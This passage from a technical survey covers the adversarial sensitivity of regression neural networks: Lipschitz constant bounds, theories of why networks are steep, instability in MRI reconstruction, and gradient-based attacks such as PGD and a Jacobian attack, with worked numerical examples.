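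If an instrument records x only to the nearest 0.05, nobody can tell this ramp from a true jump, so it makes sense to call the ramp a near-jump. The difference matters when the budget is small. With a tolerance of 0.1, no perturbation of up to 0.001 can succeed anywhere on the ramp function, because it changes the output by at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Inputs close enough to a true jump remain vulnerable however small the budget is.

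### Lower bounds from sampling

The simplest way to estimate L is to compute the Jacobian norm at many points and take the largest value, which is a lower bound on the true constant. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models with heavily rounded weights, combines this lower bound with an upper bound computed from the layers, and treats the lower bound as more accurate.

How close a lower bound comes to the exact constant depends on whether any sample lands on a steep piece. Splittgerber (2026) tested this in *ExLipBaB* on small networks that predict wine quality from 11 inputs, using a grid of five million points, or only about four values per input. The grid gave a bound of 1.68 for one network, close to the exact constant of 1.74, but it gave 1.63 for a larger network with a different activation, whose exact constant was 4.23.

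Narrow ramps are especially hard to find when there are many inputs. Suppose a network has 100 inputs and its output has a ramp along one direction, starting 0.02 away from the test input. A step of length 0.05 in that direction crosses the whole ramp. A random step of the same length typically moves only 0.005 along the ramp's direction, and reaches the ramp about twice in 100,000 tries.

Luo and colleagues describe a method called CLEVER that tries to correct for the extremes that sampling misses. It samples gradient norms around an input, fits a distribution to the largest ones and estimates the distribution's upper limit. This estimate is often close to the true local Lipschitz constant, but it may be too high or too low, so it isn't a guaranteed bound.

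### Upper bounds from the layers

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. If the first layer amplifies a change by a factor of at most 3 and the second by at most 4, the two together amplify it by at most 12. In the ℓ2 norm, a weight matrix's constant is its largest singular value, which a computer can find quickly.

The function |x| shows why the product is too large. As a two-layer ReLU network it is

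|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x). A change of 1 in x changes the pair by (1, −1), which has length √2, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is √2. The second layer adds two numbers, which amplifies a change most when both rise together, and its constant is also √2. The product is 2, but the slope of |x| is never more than 1. A slope of 2 would require both neurons to be on at once and their changes to point the same way, but one neuron is always off because x and −x cannot both be positive.

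*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) uses |x| to show how limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant restricts the functions a network can represent. No ReLU network can represent |x| exactly if the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is below 2, even though |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. When Splittgerber trained 20 ReLU networks on data from |x|, their exact Lipschitz constants averaged 1.15 and their layer products averaged 3.12.

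Layers can also amplify different directions. Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the results by 0.1 and 10 before adding them. Each layer's constant is about 10, so their product is about 100. With ReLU between the layers, the network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), whose constant is √2, or about 1.4. If all four multipliers were 1, the network would compute the same function, but the product would be √2. The product therefore depends partly on how training divided the scaling between the layers, which does not affect predictions.

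These errors multiply with depth. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if each layer amplifies mainly in one direction and those directions are random, the product overstates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of at least about π for each activation layer, or nearly 100 for a network with five weight matrices. They also trained ReLU networks with squared error on a function of two inputs, where a fine grid gives a good estimate of the true constant.

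| Layers | Largest slope found on the data | Largest slope found on a grid | Product of layer norms | Product ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 33.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 7.10 | 134 | 19 |
| 7 | 5.40 | 6.51 | 295 | 45 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 19,248 | 1,126 |

The grid estimate less than tripled between 4 layers and 10, while the product grew almost 600-fold. A large product is therefore very weak evidence that a deep network is steep. A refinement by Scaman and Virmaux, which considers neighbouring layers in pairs, cut the 10-layer product to 2,463, still 144 times the grid estimate.

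Loose constants for the activation functions add to the problem. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid's constant as 1, while Luo and colleagues prove that it is 1/4. In a network with five sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the product 1,024 times larger.

### Exact computation

For a piecewise linear network, the exact Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over its linear pieces. Splittgerber's program finds this constant without checking every piece. It starts with the whole input space and calculates an upper bound on the slope. It then splits the space according to whether one neuron is on or off, and calculates a new bound for each part. Whenever a part's upper bound is below a slope already found elsewhere, the program discards that part. If the program is stopped early, it still returns valid lower and upper bounds on the constant. The table gives its results for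 three ReLU networks in the ℓ2 norm.

| Quantity predicted | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Exact constant | Product of layer norms | Time for exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of abalone | 9 | 32 | 11.21 | 14.27 | 21 seconds |
| Wine quality | 11 | 24 | 1.74 | 5.86 | 37 seconds |
| Bike rentals | 13 | 44 | 10,802 | 30,848 | 11 hours |

The product is 1.3 to 3.4 times the exact value here, so it is less misleading than in the deeper networks. The product for the wine network may be a misprint, since Splittgerber lists the same 5.86 for a network with twice as many neurons. The bike network's constant is probably so large because the network predicts numbers of rentals, which can run into the hundreds, so the constant is not comparable with that of a network that predicts a wine score.

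Convex relaxation falls between the layer product and the exact calculation. It replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose solution is an upper bound. One such method, LipSDP, gave 11.22 on the abalone network, almost exactly the true constant. On the wine network, one version of it returned 1.30, which is below the true constant and so not an upper bound. Splittgerber attributes this to the program settling on an implausible value. The sampled lower bound of 1.68 is higher than 1.30, so it would have revealed the error without an exact calculation, which is a good reason to compute both kinds of bound.

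Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly does not scale to large networks. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Froese and colleagues extend the proof to the other common norms. They also report that for three layers, it is NP-hard even to compute an estimate guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the true value.

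The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute because a network can have so many combinations of active neurons. In the two-layer network f(x) = Σ ReLU(wᵢ·x), the gradient on each linear piece is the sum of the weight vectors wᵢ of the active neurons, and the ℓ2 constant is the length of the longest such sum. With 1,000 neurons and two inputs, there are at most 2,000 pieces to check, but with ten inputs there can be about 5 × 10²¹.

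This network is convex, meaning that its graph only curves upwards. Convexity makes some related problems easy, but not the exact computation of the ℓ2 constant. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove that, under standard assumptions, no exact method can be fundamentally faster than checking the pieces one by one. An AI pipeline and two other groups independently reached similar results. These theorems concern the worst case, so they are consistent with Splittgerber's finding that some small networks take only seconds.

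### One constant for the whole input space

Even an exact global constant can be a poor measure of a network's sensitivity. The ramp function and the straight line f(x) = 100x both have a constant of 100. A perturbation of 0.05 always changes the line's output by 5, but it never changes the ramp's output by more than 1, and over most of the input range it doesn't change it. With a tolerance of 0.1, the global constant guarantees safety only for perturbations up to 0.001. At x = 0.5, the nearest input that breaks the ramp's tolerance is just over 0.501 away, so the guarantee understates the safe distance by a factor of about 500.

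A valuation model might need a ramp like this at the edge of a popular school's catchment area and gentle slopes everywhere else. Its global Lipschitz constant would reflect the model's sensitivity for the few houses at the edge and greatly exaggerate it for all the others. Roth and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, whose scores ideally stay almost constant within a category and change sharply between categories. They add that a global constant also covers parts of the input space that contain no data. For example, a network may be very steep for houses with a negative floor area, but a seller could not exploit this because the false value would be detected.

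The gap between local and global constants varies between networks. Splittgerber computed local constants for the larger wine network over boxes of increasing size around the origin. The constant was 3.32 when every input stayed within 0.1 of zero, 3.61 within 0.2, 4.12 within 0.4 and 4.23 within 1, which was also the global value. Using the global constant in the smallest box would therefore overstate the possible change in output by only 27 per cent. Computing the local constant for that box took 5 seconds, compared with 6 minutes for the global one.

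A local Lipschitz constant depends on the region chosen. At x = 0.98 on the ramp, it is 0 for any perturbation budget up to 0.02 and 100 for any larger one, so a constant reported without its radius could be used to call the same input either stable or sensitive.

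## Where the sensitivity comes from and how much of it can be avoided

Some steepness is correct: house prices, for example, can change sharply at the edge of a school's catchment area. Other steepness comes from the network and its training. The three main explanations are that many small weights add up, that some of the randomness in the starting weights remains after training, and that networks with too few parameters memorise noisy data. In this section, d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples.

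### Many small weights

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the first explanation, often called the linearity argument, for classifiers. It rests on four premises:

- The attacker can change every input by ε, however many inputs there are.
- The average size of a weight, m, stays the same as d grows.
- The model's normal output does not grow as fast as the attack's effect.
- A trained network is nearly linear over the distance the attacker moves.

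If a network is nearly linear, an attack that changes each of its d inputs by ε can shift the output by about εmd, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. This shift grows in proportion to d, so a network with enough inputs will respond strongly to changes too small to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues support the assumption of near-linearity by pointing out that designers choose activations such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

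The second premise is wrong for standard networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers usually draw the starting weights with a variance of 1/d, so that a neuron's output has the same typical size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the shift is about ε√d. The earlier 100-weight model already follows this rule, with weights of 1/√100 = 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, the rule gives weights of 0.01, so a step of 0.1 shifts the prediction by 10, not by the 100 calculated earlier for weights of 0.1.

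Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this √d growth for nearly all standard feed-forward ReLU networks before training. The proof is about the gradients of the network's output, so it also covers regression networks. In their experiments on image classifiers, the growth persisted after both ordinary training and training on attacked images, and faded only under strong regularisation. Gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, which suggests that away from the training data they may go back to what they were before training.

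Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the third premise. They argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the normal output w·x also grows in proportion to d, so the attack gets no stronger relative to that output. They tested this on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, using 28 × 28 images and the same images enlarged to 200 × 200. The perturbation needed to fool it on 99 per cent of the digits had an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, even though the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

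These findings are compatible. Enlarging a digit mostly repeats existing information, and the trained weights are aligned with that information, so the normal output grows as fast as the attack's effect. With random weights, the contributions to the normal output mostly cancel, while the effects of the attacker's changes still add up. Regularisation probably also matters, since Tanay and Griffin note that their classifier would have been more accurate with less of it.

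Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is either all black or all white. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly, so the only way to cross its boundary is to turn the right half visibly grey. A regression model that predicts the average brightness of 5,000 pixels behaves the same way. Raising every pixel by 0.1 raises both the prediction and the true average by 0.1. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the sum of the absolute weights determines a linear model's sensitivity. That sum is 1 for an average of any number of pixels, but √d for d weights of ±1/√d.

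Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to make a model vulnerable. Training must also have left weight in directions that the task does not need. Tanay and Griffin trace this to directions in which the data hardly vary, because a model can be steep there at almost no cost in accuracy. Suppose two thermometers in the same tank always agree to within 0.001 degrees, and two models predict the tank's temperature from their readings:

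- Model A: 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂
- Model B: 10.5x₁ − 9.5x₂

On real data, the two models' predictions never differ by more than 0.01 degrees. An attacker who raises the first reading by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1 leaves Model A's prediction unchanged but raises Model B's by 2 degrees. A penalty on squared weights would strongly favour Model A, because its squared weights add up to 0.5 and Model B's add up to 200.5. Tanay and Griffin likewise found that proper regularisation removed the strongest adversarial examples. Nguyen and Raff's numerical-instability hypothesis, which a later section covers, is closely related.

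### Random weights

A second group of theorems shows that networks are already sensitive before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study networks with random weights and a single output. They scale the inputs to length √d and prove three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

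- The output has a typical size of about 1.
- The gradient has a length of about 1.
- The gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring logarithms.

With 10,000 inputs, an input vector has length 100. If all the constants are 1, a step of length 2 along the gradient changes the output by 2, give or take about 0.02. So a 2 per cent change in the input moves the output by twice its typical size. The paper presents the result as a change in the output's sign, and hence in the predicted category, but the proof is about the output's numerical value, so it also applies to regression.

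Two unrelated inputs are about 141 apart in this example, so a slope of about 0.01 would be enough for their outputs to differ by 1 or 2. The random network is about 100 times as steep as it needs to be to have the same range of outputs.

The line of work began with Daniely and Shacham's *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), whose result required every layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues removed that requirement for two-layer networks. Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) later proved that random convolutional ReLU networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, have adversarial examples. It gave no method for finding them and did not establish the smallest possible distance.

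*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) provides both under stricter assumptions. The weights must be independent Gaussians on the usual starting scale, the depth must stay constant as the image grows, and the layers must not widen much from one to the next. The activation must have a continuous second derivative, which rules out ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant length flips the output's sign with at least 95 per cent probability. If most of the input values are not close to zero, the step's length is about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388, so the perturbation is about 0.26 per cent of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the depth and the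 activation. This is essentially the smallest possible distance, because even a linear model with random weights needs a step of order ‖x‖/√d.

A simplified version of the proof follows the gradient continuously. Suppose that at the starting point the output is at most a in size and the gradient has a length of at least C, and that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope along the path then stays above 2C/3, so a path of length 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, and the output's sign must flip.

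These theorems explain trained networks only if training leaves the random slopes largely unchanged. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) shows that this happens in the "lazy" regime, where a very wide network learns while its weights barely move from their starting values. Such networks still have adversarial examples that one gradient step can find. The theorem does not cover the many practical networks whose weights move much further. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that training can lead to a fragile two-layer classifier even when a robust one exists. However, the proof depends on the way classification losses push categories apart, and squared error has no such effect.

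### Too few parameters for noisy data

The third explanation concerns the training data. Suppose two houses differ only by one square metre of floor area but sell for £40,000 apart because one seller was in a hurry. A network that reproduces both prices must have a slope of at least £40,000 per square metre somewhere between the two houses. When there are many inputs, any two houses are usually much further apart, so a function without steep slopes can fit all the prices, but that function needs many parameters.

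Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned this trade-off into a theorem about regression with squared error. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the recorded answer among examples with the same input, so even the true function has a mean squared error of σ². Suppose a model with p parameters gets its training error down to σ² − γ, for some margin γ above zero. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant L then satisfies

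L ≥ c (γ/σ) √(nd/p)

where c is a constant and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Inputs have a length of about 1, and recorded answers lie between −1 and 1.

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data. In high dimension, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost every random input, so it is very unlikely to match noisy answers that jump between −1 and 1. It fits all n of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

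The table shows the bound for 10,000 examples with 100 inputs each, so nd is one million. It sets the constants to 1 and ignores logarithms.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 40,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1 |

The smallest of these models has one parameter per example, which is usually just enough to fit the data. Fitting the data smoothly takes about 100 times as many, one for each input coordinate of each example. We learn almost nothing from the last row because two random inputs are typically about 1.4 apart, so a model that exactly fits an answer of −1 at one and 1 at the other needs a slope of at least about 1.4, however many parameters it has.

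The table shows only how the bound scales. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version with explicit constants, but the resulting bound is very weak. If each answer is −1 or 1, chosen by a coin toss, and the model halves the squared error, this version needs about 121,000 examples to hold with 99 per cent probability. With as many parameters as examples, it guarantees a slope above 1 only if each example has at least 4.8 million inputs. The law is therefore better evidence about how sensitivity changes with size than about how sensitive any particular network is.

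The result also depends on several conditions:

- **Noise.** Without it, even a small model might contain a smooth function that fits perfectly. The law also says nothing about a model whose training error stays at or above the noise level, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training early as a way to avoid the trade-off.
- **Isoperimetry.** Smooth functions of the inputs must be nearly constant in the sense that the proof uses. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere or cube satisfy this condition, as do mixtures of a limited number of such groups.
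- **Weights of limited size.** A single parameter with unlimited precision could encode a whole list of functions, so counting parameters would be meaningless.

Later work has tested how much the law depends on the last two conditions. Peter extends it to data with heavier tails, but the full bound holds only when the number of parameters is at most a modest multiple of n. Beyond that, the bound falls to order n√d/p, so a constant slope might need only about n√d parameters, or 100,000 in the example above. Peter shows that for some data this weaker bound cannot be improved. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) makes no such assumption about the data's distribution and concludes that about n parameters may be enough. The factor of d therefore depends partly on the data.

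For two-layer networks, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the weights. If the activation is ReLU or any other continuous piecewise linear function, a network with m neurons that fits n examples with noisy answers has a Lipschitz constant L of order at least √(n/m), up to a logarithm. A smooth fit therefore needs roughly one neuron per example. The proof looks at the kinks in the network's function. At a typical point on one kink, every other part of the network is linear, so nothing can cancel the change in slope there. That change can be at most 2L, which limits the size of every kink however large the weights are. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that some three-layer networks with unlimited weights violate the law.

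### What the law says about larger networks

The law is a lower bound, so having more than nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible but does not guarantee that a network will be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough by placing a small bump at each training point, with a height equal to the recorded answer. The resulting function fits every example and its slope is bounded by a constant, but it predicts zero away from the training data, so it is useless as a model. The proof gives no reason to expect gradient training to find a function that is both smooth and accurate.

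Larger networks can stay fragile. Peter cites a 2023 study in which Bombari and colleagues analyzed random-feature models, which keep their first layer random and train only the last. By the study's measure of sensitivity, these models were fragile at every size, while some models that approximate lazy training became robust once they had about nd parameters. Robustness therefore depends on the architecture and training method as well as the parameter count.

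Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments on image classifiers, but warn that the comparison is highly speculative. For 60,000 handwritten digits, they assume that the images vary in only 15 to 150 directions, which gives one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust networks appeared at between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they predict that robustness needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robustly trained networks of the time had. That prediction assumes thousands of effective dimensions, but they also cite an estimate of about 40, which gives only 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed. The two predictions differ by an unexplained factor of at least 18, so they are weak evidence that those networks were too small.

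### The error that no method can avoid

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, study how well the best possible method could do, which these explanations don't cover. They first suppose that the true function is known. The model receives an altered input that several original inputs could have produced. Its best prediction is halfway between the largest and smallest true values at those inputs, and its worst error is half the gap between those values.

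In the house example, a dishonest owner can change the distance to the station by up to 1 km. If the owner reports 3 km, the house could be as close as 2 km and worth £470,000, or as far as 4 km and worth £410,000. The best valuation is £440,000, which could be wrong by up to £30,000 no matter how much data or training the model has had. A house that really is 3 km away is also worth £440,000, so knowing about the attack does not improve the valuation when prices follow a straight line.

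The midpoint does help where the true function bends. On the earlier ramp function, which rises from 0 to 1 just above x = 1, the true input behind a reported 0.98 could be on either side of the ramp if the budget is 0.05. Predicting the function's value at 0.98, which is 0, could be wrong by 1, while predicting the midpoint, 0.5, could be wrong by at most 0.5. Halving the worst error is the largest possible gain, because the true function's worst error is never more than twice the smallest achievable.

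In practice the true function is unknown and has to be estimated from noisy examples. Peng and Yang measure a method by its expected error on the hardest function in a given class, and call the smallest achievable value the minimax risk. For the largest error anywhere in the input space, they prove that this risk is, up to constant factors, the sum of two terms:

ordinary estimation error + largest unavoidable error under attack

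Their other paper, which the report introduced earlier, extends this to average errors. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the true function has smoothness β, the best achievable mean squared error under attack is of order

n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + ε^(2·min(β, 1))

Here β = 1 means, roughly, that the function has a limited slope, and larger values mean that its slope also changes smoothly. The budget ε is measured in the ℓ2 norm. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

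With two inputs, β = 1 and 10,000 examples, the square root of the first term is 0.1. An attack much smaller than 0.1 therefore adds little to the ordinary error, while a larger one adds more error than was already there. With 100 million examples, the threshold falls to 0.01. With 20 inputs and 10,000 examples, it is 0.66, because an arbitrary function of 20 inputs is so hard to estimate that the ordinary error exceeds the effect of all but the largest attacks. These figures ignore constants and describe the hardest function in the class, so a particular function may be much easier to learn.

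One way to reach these rates for the largest error is to take an optimal ordinary estimator and replace its prediction at each input with the midpoint of its highest and lowest predictions within the budget. In a simulation with two inputs and 200 examples, this lowered the attacked error by 19 per cent compared with ordinary local linear regression, which fits a separate linear model around each point. Penalising the slope of each local model lowered it by less than 1 per cent, because the penalty does not stop neighbouring models from giving different predictions.

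For average errors, Peng and Yang divide the input space into cells and fit a polynomial to the examples in a neighbourhood of each cell's centre. Against small attacks, the usual neighbourhood size is optimal. Against larger ones, the neighbourhood should grow in proportion to the attack, which averages out any narrow feature the attacker could reach. This requires knowing the attack's size and the function's smoothness, but a version that chooses the neighbourhood from the data loses at most a logarithmic factor. It is still unknown whether adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples, reaches the same rates.

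A regression estimator can have good average accuracy on clean inputs and still be vulnerable to attack. Peng and Yang describe an estimator that is accurate everywhere except at an enormous number of isolated, evenly spaced points. Random test inputs almost never land on these points, so the estimator's clean error is close to optimal. But every input is near one of them, so an attacker can always reach one with a tiny perturbation. The true function in this example is zero everywhere, so all of the error under attack is avoidable.

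### Image reconstruction: the network or the problem

Medical imaging is a good test of whether the sensitivity comes from learning or from the problem itself, because classical methods do the same job without training. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records measurements y = Ax of an image x, where A is a known matrix. To shorten the scan, it records fewer measurements than there are pixels, and either a classical algorithm or a regression network then reconstructs the whole image.

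In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six reconstruction networks for MRI and computed tomography. They used gradients to search for small perturbations that changed a network's output as much as possible, and found some that were almost invisible in the original image but caused severe artefacts in the reconstruction. Some networks also blurred or lost small added details, and some produced worse images when given more measurements. Classical sparsity-based methods, which look for an image that matches the measurements and has a simple description, stayed stable on the same perturbed data.

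That comparison favoured the classical methods, because the perturbations had been designed to fool the networks. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) designed separate perturbations for each method. Their classical method was total-variation minimisation, which steers the reconstruction towards images with few abrupt changes in brightness and has proven stability guarantees. Across several simulated problems and real MRI data, standard networks withstood random noise and adversarial perturbations about as well as the classical method. They also found that training on noise-free measurements could make a network unstable, and that adding a little noise during training helped. Some of the instability in earlier networks may therefore have come from unrealistic training data.

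*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) compared trained networks, sparsity-based methods and untrained networks, which are fitted afresh to each scan. All of them were vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, including those that had learned nothing from other images. They also lost similar amounts of accuracy on data that differed from their tuning data. Methods with better overall image quality recovered fine details better. Although Genzel and colleagues call networks resilient and Darestani and colleagues call every method vulnerable, both found that trained networks were not clearly less robust than classical methods.

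*The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) explains why the problem itself can force instability. Suppose two images differ by a small lesion, and the distance between them is 1, but the distance between their measurements is only 0.01. Any method, learned or not, that reconstructs both images to within 0.1 must turn that 0.01 difference in measurements into a difference of at least 0.8 in its outputs, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 80. A method with a smaller constant must reconstruct at least one of the images with an error above 0.1, perhaps by leaving out the lesion. An attacker who can change the measurements by 0.01 can make the two images indistinguishable, and by Peng and Yang's midpoint argument the worst error is then at least 0.5.

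Training can still make a network more sensitive than the problem requires. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) proved that adding random noise during training gives the most robust possible estimator for a simple linear denoising problem. In experiments with deep networks, adding noise also made MRI reconstruction considerably more robust, though not always as robust as possible. The networks trained without it were therefore more sensitive than they had to be. For scans with few measurements, no training method can remove the remaining sensitivity without losing some detail, and the surest remedy is to record more measurements.

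## How attacks find the most damaging perturbation

An attacker who wants the largest possible error has to solve this problem:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − r‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here r is the reference value, usually the recorded answer y. The set of allowed perturbations has a simple shape, but the error can have many separate peaks within it, and no fast method is guaranteed to find the highest. The error an attack finds is therefore only a lower bound on the largest possible error. Attacks make the problem manageable by treating the network as linear over one long step or many short ones.

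### PGD with squared error

Under an ℓ∞ budget, projected gradient descent works as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. At the current input x′, compute the gradient of the squared error, g = 2(f(x′) − y) ∇f(x′).
3. Move every input by a small step α in the direction that raises the error, to x′ + α · sign(g).
4. If any input is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
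5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The attack performs gradient ascent, despite the word "descent" in its name. Under an ℓ2 budget, step 3 moves a distance α along g, and step 4 shortens δ to length ε if it is longer than that. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) uses the ℓ2 version for regression because an ℓ2 budget allows the same distance in every direction.

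A small example shows what repeating the step adds. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10x₁x₂, with x = (0, 0) and y = −0.05, so the prediction of 0 is slightly too high. The perturbation budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.05.

| Step | Current input | Output | Slopes of the output | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.05, 0) |
| 2 | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | (1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.05) |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.15 | (1.5, 1) | (0.15, 0.1), brought back to (0.1, 0.1) |

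The final output is 0.2, the highest value within the budget. The fast gradient sign method would reach only 0.1, because the gradient with respect to the second input is zero at the start, and that input affects the output only after the first has changed.

The steps must add up to more than the budget ε, or one step in the wrong direction would leave the attack short of it. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), which attacks a model that forecasts electricity prices, uses ten steps of 4ε/30, a total of 1.33ε.

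### When the squared error is a poor guide

Like the fast gradient sign method, PGD has no gradient to follow when the prediction is exact or when the clean prediction serves as the reference value, because 2(f(x′) − y) ∇f(x′) is then zero. A random start solves this by introducing an error, which can be tiny because the sign function ignores the size of the gradient. But whether the attack then raises or lowers the prediction depends on the random start.

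Even when the error is nonzero, its gradient can lead an attack in the less damaging direction. Suppose a prediction is 1 too high, and the attacker could raise it by 2 or lower it by 10. PGD on the squared error raises it and ends with an error of 3. Lowering it would give an error of 9, but PGD misses this because the error would first have to shrink to zero, and PGD follows the gradient toward higher error.

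A better attack follows the gradient of the network's output f instead of the gradient of the squared error. It runs once to maximize f and once to minimize it, then keeps whichever result is further from y. This takes twice as much computation, but it works just as well when the original prediction is exact.

An attack on a network that scores the quality of photographs can change a score most by pushing it toward the farther end of the scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, a score of 90 can rise by only 10 but fall by 90. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) therefore replaces squared error with a loss that pushes scores down if they start above a midpoint and up if they start below it.

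### The Jacobian attack

When the output is a vector, an attacker has more than two directions to choose from. Gupta and colleagues find the best single step by making two approximations. They replace f(x + δ) with f(x) + J(x)δ, and the recorded answer with the clean prediction. The problem becomes

maximise ‖Jδ‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

(The paper prints "minimize" here, but its solutions are for the maximum.) The largest value is ε times the operator norm of the Jacobian. For several pairs of norms, a formula gives the perturbation that reaches it:

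- **ℓ2 budget, ℓ2 output change.** The squared output change is δᵀJᵀJδ, so the best direction is the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue.
- **ℓ2 budget, ℓ∞ output change.** Only the output that moves most counts. The attacker picks the longest row of J and moves along it.
- **ℓ∞ budget, ℓ∞ output change.** Each input can contribute up to ε times its absolute slope. The attacker picks the row with the largest sum of absolute slopes and moves every input by ε in the direction of its sign.
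- **ℓ1 budget.** The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Splitting this budget between inputs gives an output change no larger than spending it all on the best one, so the attacker changes only the input whose column of J has the largest norm.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and its Jacobian J has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Then JᵀJ has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and it multiplies the vector (1, 1) by 45 and the vector (1, −1) by 5. The worst ℓ2 direction is therefore (1, 1)/√2, which the network stretches by √45, or about 6.7. With a budget of 0.1, each input moves by 0.071 and the outputs move by 0.21 and 0.64, a combined length of 0.67. A perturbation of the same size along (1, −1)/√2 moves the output by only 0.22.

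| Budget of 0.1 in | Output change measured in | Best perturbation | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | (0.071, 0.071) | 0.67 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | (0.062, 0.078) | 0.64 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.7 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ2 | (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | (0, 0.1) | 0.5 |

The ℓ∞ attack moves the second output by 0.1 × (4 + 5) = 0.9. Under an ℓ1 budget, an attacker would change the first input to do the most total damage, or the second to do the most damage to a single output.

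The perturbations δ and −δ are equally damaging in the linear approximation but not in the real network, because the network is nonlinear and the clean prediction already has some error. Gupta and colleagues run the network with each perturbation and keep the one that gives the larger error against the recorded answer, so their attack tries both raising and lowering the prediction. They also tried refining the result with projected gradient steps, which gave only a marginal improvement.

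With only one output, the attack is one step along the gradient of that output, tried in both directions.

### The hard case, and a convex version

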